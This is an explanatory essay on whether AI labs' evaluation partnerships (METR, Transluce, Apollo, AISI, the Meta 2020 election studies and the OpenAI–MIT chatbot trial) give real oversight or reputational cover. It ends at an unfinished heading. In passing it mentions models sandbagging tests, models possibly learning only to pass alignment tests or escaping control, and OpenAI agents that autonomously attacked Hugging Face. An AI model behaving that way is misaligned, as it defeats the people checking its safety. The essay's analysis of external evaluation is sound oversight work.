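# University, nonprofit and government partnerships with AI labs: real oversight or reputational cover

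## What counts as oversight, and how a partnership can fall short of it

AI labs are companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A lab knows far more about its models than outsiders do because it holds the training records, unreleased versions, internal test results and staff messages debating them. Outsiders see some of this through partnerships, in which a lab lets a university, nonprofit or government body study or test its systems, usually under a contract that sets what they may examine and publish. Without such an agreement, outsiders have little to study beyond the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how third-party checks of AI companies could work, reports that most outside assessments still rely on public products and information.

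Most university partnerships are joint research projects. The academics bring methods and academic credibility, and the lab brings data, money or both. Meta worked this way with academics studying the 2020 US election, and OpenAI ran a joint trial with MIT.

Nonprofit partnerships centre on testing. An evaluator is an outside person or organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR and Transluce, and others are companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR. During 2026, some evaluators began to work as "embedded" evaluators, on a lab's premises or systems for a set period.

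Government partnerships run mainly through two state bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Several organizations can test the same model. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named both bodies, under their older names, as testers of its o3 model, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said outside assessors had tested early checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training) as well as the near-final model.

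### Why labs invite outsiders, and why outsiders accept

One reason for an AI lab to involve outsiders is their expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests as a protection against blind spots and a company's tendency to confirm what it already believes. Its best example is gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI planned to release for anyone to download and retrain. To find out whether a malicious user could retrain it into a dangerous tool for biology or hacking, OpenAI's staff tried to do so themselves and asked outside assessors to criticise the attempt over several weeks. The assessors' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

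Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. The evaluators review the material on the public's behalf, and the public has to take on trust whatever they are not allowed to disclose.

A lab under pressure may also promise more oversight than it delivers. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedded evaluators with "employee-like" access, close to that of the lab's own risk staff, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised the same. OpenAI announced its programme in November, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many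 safety researchers found it much narrower than the promise.

Outsiders agree to these partnerships because they get things they cannot get elsewhere. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a typical arrangement: six weeks on site, access to at least one unreleased OpenAI model, and the models' raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Other evaluators do take fees. University researchers may want data on real users that only the company holds. Outsiders can also gain influence, because they can get a fault fixed if they find it before release, as the gpt-oss reviewers did with OpenAI's method. Since they could lose these benefits, outsiders who hope to be invited back have a motive to soften their first report, whether or not they ever act on that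 motive.

### Oversight and reputational cover

Oversight is examination by outsiders who can find a fault, report it without the lab's consent, and reach someone able to act on it. All three are necessary, because an evaluator who finds a flaw but isn't allowed to report it protects nobody, and a published finding may change nothing if no one has to respond to it.

Reputational cover, also called credibility laundering, is the credibility a lab gains from an outsider's name when the outsider could not have reported a bad result. A reader can detect it by asking what the public would have read if the evaluator had found something terrible. If the public would have read much the same report, or would have read nothing and not noticed, then the favourable report carries no information. The contract can produce this even when the evaluator is honest and the lab is sincere.

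Most partnerships fall somewhere between real oversight and reputational cover, and observers disagree about where. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is milder about OpenAI's agreements, welcoming them as voluntary work with credible partners but insisting that they do not meet Altman's pledge. The two assessments differ partly because they use different standards. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Gyges holds METR to that comparison, under which it falls short because a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

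Five questions help to place a given partnership:

- Who chooses what the outsiders examine?
- What can they see?
- Who pays them, and who can end the arrangement?
- Who decides what they publish?
- Who must act on a finding?

An evaluation's scope is the agreed list of questions, models and records that the evaluator may examine. An evaluator asked only to test whether a model helps with bioweapons will not report that the same model lies to its supervisors. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that whenever an assessment involves non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its scope, timing and publication.

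How well an evaluator can cover that scope depends on its access. OpenAI notes that some assessors read its models' chains of thought, which let them spot behaviour that might not show anywhere else, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Access to employees matters as much as access to files. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators learn what they are missing by interviewing employees.

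OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the most direct form of influence, but the client still chooses whom to hire next time. Economists' field experiments on auditors' pay are directly relevant to this problem. An evaluator with its own funds is in a stronger position, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But independent funding does not secure access, and a lab that can end access at will still has leverage over the evaluator that donors cannot remove.

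A lab's control over publication can range from a right to redact particular information in a report to a veto over the whole report. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to submit publications for "review and approval in writing", which amounts to a veto. OpenAI says the purpose is to protect confidentiality and check factual accuracy, and it points to several reports that came out after its review. The excerpts also make the agreement's terms confidential, so an assessor bound by them could not tell readers about the veto without permission.

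The position had shifted a year later, when Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called it essential that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right to describe the terms lets an evaluator say what it requested, what the lab refused or redacted, and how that affected the conclusions. The arithmetic below suggests that the clause matters a good deal, though it looks minor. An industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, has published minimum conditions for such work.

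Nonprofits and universities are weakest on the last question, about action, because neither can order a lab to do anything. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some standing, but it belongs to the organisation under review.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 30% of new models have a serious flaw, and that a competent evaluator with good access catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. These numbers are invented to illustrate the stakes.

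Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw once a report is in hand:

P(flaw | report) = P(report | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ [P(report | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(report | sound) × P(sound)]

A flawed model gets a clean report 20% of the time and a sound one 90% of the time. So after a clean report the chance of a flaw is

0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 9%

and after an adverse report it is

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 77%.

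Either report should change a reader's mind a lot. Out of 1,000 models, 690 get a clean report, and 60 of those still have the flaw.

Now weaken the access. The lab keeps the evaluator away from unreleased versions and chains of thought, and detection falls from 80% to 30%, with false alarms as before. A flawed model now passes 70% of the time:

0.7 × 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.21 ÷ 0.84 = 25%.

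The report may read word for word like the earlier one. It has lowered the risk by five points instead of twenty-one.

Next, restore the good access but let the lab hire three evaluators, whose errors are independent, and publish one clean result if it gets any. A flawed model fails to produce a clean report only if all three evaluators catch it, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. So a flawed model yields something to publish in 48.8% of cases, and a sound model in 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%:

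0.488 × 0.3 ÷ (0.488 × 0.3 + 0.999 × 0.7) = 0.146 ÷ 0.846 ≈ 17%.

The figure depends on the three evaluators being independent. If they all used the same tests and made the same mistakes, the lab would gain nothing by hiring three, and the figure would go back to 9%.

Finally, suppose there is one evaluator with good access, but the lab's review softens half of all adverse reports until they read as clean. A flawed model then appears clean with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and a sound one with probability 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95:

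0.6 × 0.3 ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 21%.

A model that still receives an adverse report has a 77% chance of being flawed, because softening halves the number of adverse reports for flawed and sound models alike. A reader who suspects interference should therefore give clean reports less weight but keep adverse ones at full weight.

| Arrangement | Chance of a flaw after a published clean report |
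|---|---|
| No report at all, no testing | 30% |
| Good access, free publication | 9% |
| Shallow access | 25% |
| Best of three evaluators | 17% |
| Half of adverse reports softened | 21% |

A reader who doesn't know the terms will assume the 9% figure applies to all of these clean reports. The true figure is roughly 9 to 16 points higher in these cases, and that gap is credibility the lab has not earned. In the extreme case, the outsider could not have reported a bad result at all, so flawed and sound models both get clean reports. The true figure then stays at 30%, and the whole apparent improvement is reputational cover. The right to describe the terms matters because it lets the reader use 25% instead of 9% for a shallow test, although it does not make the test any deeper.

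### What silence reveals

Often no report appears. A famous result in economics implies that silence is risky for a lab with something to hide. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may label a box vaguely or leave it blank, but may not lie. A buyer who sees a blank box should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

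If sellers of different quality make the same vague statement, buyers cannot tell them apart and offer them all a price in between. The best seller can then earn more by making an exact, provable statement, so it does. Once it has, buyers offer the rest less, and the next best seller has a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst sellers remain vague, a process economists call unravelling. The argument applies even to a monopolist, and no law has to compel disclosure.

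Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot falsify them. If both sides act in their own interest and the buyer draws sensible conclusions from what the salesman reports or omits, the salesman discloses everything that matters.

If everyone knows that every model gets one test and that labs publish only clean results, they can infer that a model with no report failed. With the invented numbers, a missing report therefore implies the same 77% as an adverse report, so the lab gains nothing by withholding the result.

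The result depends on conditions that AI testing often fails to meet. Grossman assumes that false statements are impossible, that checking a statement costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller is informed. Milgrom states that the buyer must be able to detect withholding, which amounts to verifying the sentence "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable few, and a rational buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. A lab that condenses months of testing into a page of highlights is in a similar position to the salesman if its readers are as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer.

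Secret testing breaks the condition that matters most. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits Dye (1985) with the basic case: the seller may have no evidence at all, and a seller with bad evidence can pretend to be in that position. Unravelling then fails. Suppose labs secretly have half of all models tested, and only clean reports ever appear. A flawed model produces silence if nobody tested it or if the test caught the flaw, with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. For a sound model the figure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. So

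P(flaw | silence) = 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.655 ≈ 41%.

When no report is published, the reader's estimate rises from 30% to 41%, although the hidden adverse reports would have justified 77%. About three quarters of the justified increase is lost because the reader can't tell models with hidden adverse reports from models that nobody tested. Even if 90% of models were tested, the estimate would rise only to 65%. A public register of which models had been tested, even without results, would restore the full 77% for every listed model without a clean report.

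Later theory gives other reasons why bad news can stay hidden. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists costs of disclosure and naive audiences among the known obstacles to unravelling. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies audiences with only a few possible actions, such as a policymaker choosing among a handful of options, which fits AI well. Suppose a regulator would halt a release only if it put the chance of a flaw above 50%. If silence left its estimate at 41%, the model would be released, even though the suppressed report would have stopped it. However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the costs of disclosure can itself lead people to reveal unfavourable news.

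### Legitimate secrets, and useful work short of oversight

AI labs can have good reasons not to disclose information. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Publishing every detail of a successful attack on a lab's safeguards, for example, would show others how to repeat it. But when a lab withholds or redacts information, readers cannot tell whether it did so for reasons like these or to hide wrongdoing.

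A recent exchange in Britain shows how hard this is to settle. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in a METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. He declined to supply it even to the committee. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. If one thinks AI is already advancing too fast, the concern about accelerating other developers is more than self-interest. But the public can't check whether that concern is justified, and giving the committee confidential access would seem to address much of it.

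METR's arrangement with Anthropic partly remedies this problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. Readers still cannot see the redacted evidence, but they have a rough idea of which findings depend on it. The review also shows that a lab can hold a right to redact and still be criticized. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

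Partnerships with even more restrictive terms have given outsiders knowledge they would not otherwise have. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, then approved which of the non-public details METR could disclose. That control means the arrangement falls short of oversight as defined above, but the report still gave the public an outside account of how several labs use and monitor AI internally. Similarly, in the invented example, a shallow test that leaves the risk at 25% is better than no test, as long as nobody presents it as a deep one.

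Better contracts would not close the whole gap either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can support. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and when a model scores well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to pass them. For that kind of risk, even an unrestricted and well-funded evaluator may be unable to reach the 80% detection rate in the example. Cotra proposes making the evidence itself public so that many people can argue over it, which is the remedy a lab with secrets to protect will find hardest to accept.

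## Meta and the academics who studied the 2020 US election

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a group of academics run experiments on live Facebook and Instagram feeds to study ranking algorithms, the software that decides which posts each user sees and in what order. Meta promised not to block any result, giving up the power to approve publication that OpenAI's contracts still reserved five years later. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a survey of research methods, still calls the project the most notable case of a platform opening its experimental tools to academics. The project is a good test of how much freedom to publish helps outsiders when the company controls most other things.

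### Who took part, and on what terms

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its other 15 members, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, followed the project for three years as its independent observer. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the members already had links to Social Science One, an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook data, and that one could argue Meta had vetted them in advance. Five of the 17 were faculty or alumni of the Annenberg School for Communication, according to the school's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Still, Wagner says some of the team were longtime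 critics of Meta.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, acknowledges that Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection. The academics took no payment themselves because they expected intense scrutiny and wanted no financial tie. This was stricter than usual for their field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half the field's research in top journals has disclosable links to industry.

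Academics who want a platform's raw data often become its temporary employees. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that the team turned this option down. Because they refused Meta's money, its members never held the raw records of individual users, but they could read and check the code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it.

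On paper, the academics had strong rights over the results. They preregistered the analyses, filing a plan of what they would measure and how before they had any data. That makes it hard for anyone to search for a flattering comparison afterwards. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the academic lead authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta agreed not to require its approval before publication. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before they came out.

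Meta kept a veto over study designs. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) says Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or "infeasibility" reasons. Meta seems to have interpreted "infeasibility" broadly. Some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation or helped people tell true claims from false ones. Wagner told Hendrix that Meta would not allow experiments that might create new ways of changing how Facebook worked. The academics could remove or reduce existing parts of the feed and pay people to leave the platform.

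### Three experiments on the feed

The three best-known experiments each ran from late September to late December 2020. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds, and those who accepted agreed to share their activity and answer up to five surveys about their politics. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the Facebook invitation accepted, by Iyer's account, and they used Facebook more heavily than most. The researchers weighted the survey results to reflect the wider population of users.

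One experiment tested a popular proposal to replace the algorithm with a feed that shows the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual algorithm. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut their exposure to uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The change had no significant effect on users' political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters).

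*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a second experiment, involving another 23,000 or so Facebook users. The researchers removed every reshared post from the feeds of a random group. That group saw far less political news, from both reliable and unreliable sources, and knew less about current events afterwards, but was no less polarised. Andrew Guess, the lead author, told Princeton SPIA that reshared posts come more often from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones, so removing them all leaves people less informed on balance.

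Nyhan and colleagues studied echo chambers. Among all adult US Facebook users, they found that the median user got 50.4% of what they saw from "like-minded" friends, pages and groups, meaning those that a Facebook classifier placed on the user's side politically. Then, for half of a sample of 23,377 people, they moved such content down the feed. On a typical day, someone in the control group saw 143 like-minded posts out of 267, and someone in the treatment group saw 92 out of 255. Much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning rather than from the other side. Posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55% of views. The researchers detected no effect on eight preregistered measures of political attitudes, and they could rule out any change of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which would move a person from the middle of the population to about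 the 55th percentile.

These null results are informative because the samples were large enough to reveal small effects and Meta could not have suppressed a large one. They apply to a narrow situation, though. Most participants had been using Facebook for years, and the treatment lasted three months at the height of a bitter campaign. Wagner thinks polarisation is least likely to fall during an election. Nyhan and colleagues add that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and that increasing it might have a larger effect.

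The project also published findings less favorable to Meta. A fourth paper, published in July 2023, tracked political news among 208 million US users. According to Iyer's summary, liberals and conservatives saw quite separate sets of news, the algorithm and users' own choices both widened the gap, and most of the misinformation circulated among conservatives. A 2025 preprint reported that paying people to leave Facebook for six weeks before the election made them feel slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations.

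The academics had control of the papers but not of the publicity. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Stroud responded, in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, that this was "not the statement we would make". Wagner objected that nobody serious had claimed social media was the only cause. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers appeared, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. *Science* also spun the results, titling its package "Wired to Split" and declining a request from both Meta and the academics to add a question mark. One of the journal's staff wrote to Meta that the findings suggested Meta's algorithms were an important part of what keeps people divided.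 That is hard to reconcile with the experiments unless "divided" refers only to what people read.

### Wagner's verdict

Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. His commentary in *Science*, "Independence by Permission" (2023), judged the studies trustworthy, rigorous and ethical, and accepted that the academics could not have done them any other way. He still advised against using the project as a model. Guess, however, told Princeton SPIA that the project was a successful model for collaboration.

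Wagner's objections concern the research process before publication. He argues that independent research on social media should not rely wholly on the company for funding, and that researchers need the raw data, a way to learn how the platform works, and influence over the order in which the work gets done. The project failed on the first two. He adds that its use of unpaid academics would be hard to repeat elsewhere, because researchers in many countries could not afford to work for free or to hire their own assistants and press team, as this group did.

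The most instructive problem was learning how the platform works. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He saw one episode that fit this description. Academics working on one paper asked for network data, which shows who follows whom, and understood Meta to have refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, since another team on the project was already working with a different kind. Wagner told Hendrix that he could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. But he found Meta's researchers keen to help with questions of method.

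He described the general difficulty in a passage that Platformer quotes: "researchers don't know what they don't know". Even writing papers jointly with Meta's staff did not fully solve this problem. In November 2023, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which withdrew a row from a supplementary table because it did not measure enforcement of the Meta policy it claimed to describe. The error was minor and did not affect the findings, but it is the kind of mistake people make about a system they only partly know.

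The order of publication also favoured Meta, whatever the reason. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects. They recommended finishing those first, and the academics agreed. This order made scientific sense, since experiments are quicker to analyse than the larger descriptive studies and prestigious journals like them. But it meant that headlines in July 2023 mostly said Facebook was not the problem, while at least a dozen papers remained unfinished. Wagner concluded that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

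### The emergency changes to the algorithm

A year later, outsiders found a problem that the project's safeguards had not dealt with. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed during the experiment to push down news from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed study had not reported these changes. Its control group was supposed to represent Facebook's normal algorithm but received an emergency version for part of the study.

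Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate Facebook dataset that records how often users view web links. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by their accuracy ratings from the site Media Bias/Fact Check and tracked views over a year. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes might therefore account for a considerable part of that difference.

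A rough calculation shows how much. Call the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed C. The algorithm's users saw 0.591C. If the emergency changes had cut their exposure by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have given them

0.591C ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78C,

which is 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41% less. If the cut began only on 3 November, it covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days and averaged about 13%. The normal algorithm would then have given them

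0.591C ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.68C,

or 32% less. On either assumption the algorithm still shows people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed does, though by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

These figures are only indicative, because they assume that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed and that the two teams measured the same thing. Their measures differed somewhat, since Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users with two or more misinformation reports against them. A surge of false claims about the election may also have hidden part of the drop, in which case the 24% understates the effect of the changes.

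The changes' effect on the finding about attitudes is harder to determine. If the ordinary algorithm makes people more hostile by showing them more falsehoods, a comparison with a version that showed fewer would miss some of the harm. The like-minded experiment ran on the same dates, so the same doubt applies to it. Nobody has shown that the attitude results would have been different without the changes, and Bagchi and colleagues say only that some of the other results may not replicate.

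Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time. Both the company and the academics said that Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The academics had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. None of this quite answers the criticism, because the critics had not accused Meta of editing the paper. The academics should have reported all 63 changes if Meta told them about every one, and they had no way to find any that Meta left out. Preregistration could not help, because it binds only the researchers, and the platform can still change its product partway through the study.

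The journal's editor said that no correction was warranted but that, with another election coming, "we care about people citing this paper". In a *Science* editorial, *Context matters in social media*, Thorp and Vinson (2024) called for more attention to a complicated subject. Guess (2024) did publish a correction to the paper that December, though its index entry does not link it to the emergency changes.

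A later study from the partnership supports the view that the changes mattered. Published in December 2024, it examined how posts spread on Facebook between July 2020 and February 2021. Iyer reports that views of widely shared misinformation fell to nearly zero in the two weeks before the election, and that the authors credit the break-glass measures. This dates the effect earlier than Bagchi and colleagues did, perhaps because the study counted individual posts that fact-checkers had rated false. If the earlier date is right, the emergency version was in place for more of the experiment, and the 22% estimate is more accurate than the 32% estimate.

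Meta would not let the academics devise new ways of improving the feed, even though it was trying out dozens of its own during the same months. Those were arguably the most interesting experiments on Facebook that year, and the public still does not know when most of them ran or what effect they had.

### The question the academics could not ask

A newer experiment on X suggests that the choice of research question mattered as much as the state of the algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) needed no permission from the company for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, because in 2023 any X user could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They recruited users through a polling firm and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter of these had been using the chronological feed beforehand,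 so the study could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

Turning off the algorithmic feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes, just as at Meta, but turning it on moved people to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The difference seems to arise because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

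The X result shows that removing an algorithm in an experiment can have no measurable effect even when the algorithm has had one. Meta's partners removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years, so their null result is weak evidence of how it had already affected them. X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner, so its result does not prove that Facebook's algorithm changed anyone's opinions.

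The partnership does not look like reputational cover on the questions it asked, because findings that were bad for Meta would have been published. But Meta ruled out some questions and knew things about its own system that the academics could not find out. Rigorous methods and the right to publish did not change that. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* notes that academics who study drugs or tobacco can often generate their own data, whereas only the platform has the records. Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, is more pessimistic about the whole method. He considers the project the best work empirical social science has produced on the subject, but thinks its precise estimates describe a platform that changes too fast for anyone to repeat the work.

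### Social Science One

Facebook's previous attempt to share data with researchers had gone wrong because of delays and missing data. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data, it promised them a huge dataset on the links people shared and viewed, through a consortium called Social Science One. The data took so long to arrive that the project's biggest funders left, and it covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity made their political leanings clear. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reports that academics had been using it for two years. At least 110 researchers had received it, according to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*.

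An outsider, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, caught the error by comparing the dataset with figures that Facebook had released to the public, the *Independent* reported. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their own study on the corrected data, the estimated share of clicks going to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The faulty version had made Facebook look worse than it was, which points to carelessness rather than manipulation.

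Social Science One let researchers analyse Facebook's data by themselves, but they knew too little about how the company had put it together. In the election project, they worked with Meta employees who could explain the data, but had no access to the raw data. The older scheme still proved useful, because Bagchi and colleagues used its dataset of links to check the election study without Meta's involvement. As of September 2024, however, Facebook had not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to run the same check on the 2024 presidential election. Wagner and Bagchi's team both concluded that researchers need a legal right to such data.

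## OpenAI's joint trial with MIT and its grants to universities

OpenAI was more accommodating to its academic partners than Meta, which would not let its own build new versions of the Facebook feed. For a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab on whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, OpenAI configured special versions of the chatbot, including one with a more engaging personality than the public product had. The partners published the trial in March 2025, along with a study of ordinary users' conversations. That same month OpenAI launched a $50 million programme of support for universities, including MIT. The programme mostly helps academics use OpenAI's products rather than examine them.

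### The trial

Concern about users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT began with advanced voice mode, a May 2024 feature that lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. Outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their early access ended, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI had never studied users' attachment to ChatGPT, so its safety researchers worked with an MIT team that specialised in how people interact with computers.

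*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and received $100 if they finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to a type of conversation. The conversations covered personal topics, impersonal ones such as budgeting, or whatever the participant liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning signs of addiction such as withdrawal and loss of control.

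OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a post written jointly with MIT, reported that brief use of voice mode was associated with better well-being and prolonged daily use with worse outcomes. A revised version of the trial paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by the same eleven authors, found no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions. Instead, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, so the company's own staff co-wrote a less flattering account of its product than the one it had announced.

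The early voice result came from comparing the groups after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. If an engaging voice keeps people talking, that adjustment removes part of the effect the trial was meant to measure, a weakness that random assignment could not fix.

The revised null result needs some care too. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the smallest difference that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, was roughly

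2.8 × √(2 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations.

Adjusting for people's starting scores lowers this figure, to about 0.13 if starting and final scores correlate at 0.8. The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. Most participants did little more than their five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

The finding about heavy use is harder to interpret because nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT more. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports a correlation of −0.217 between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in people's social contact, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Using the chatbot may have displaced contact with friends, or people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to it. People with less social contact at the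 start did use it more, though the correlation was only −0.09.

The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, when participants had already been using the chatbot for days. Of those who enrolled, 61% did not finish. If people who disliked the chatbot's effect on them were more likely to quit, the trial understates the harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, which Phang and colleagues list among the things they would change. Participants were on average slightly less lonely after four weeks and also socialized less, but the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

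The engaging voice with no set task was the most common condition among the top tenth of participants by ChatGPT use, a detail that deserved more attention than it got. This is only a count within about 98 people, but it suggests that the product's design may influence how long people use it. The joint post put more weight on "how people choose to use the model and their personal circumstances". A trial that randomised the features meant to prolong a session would test whether those choices are as free as that wording implies.

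### The conversation logs

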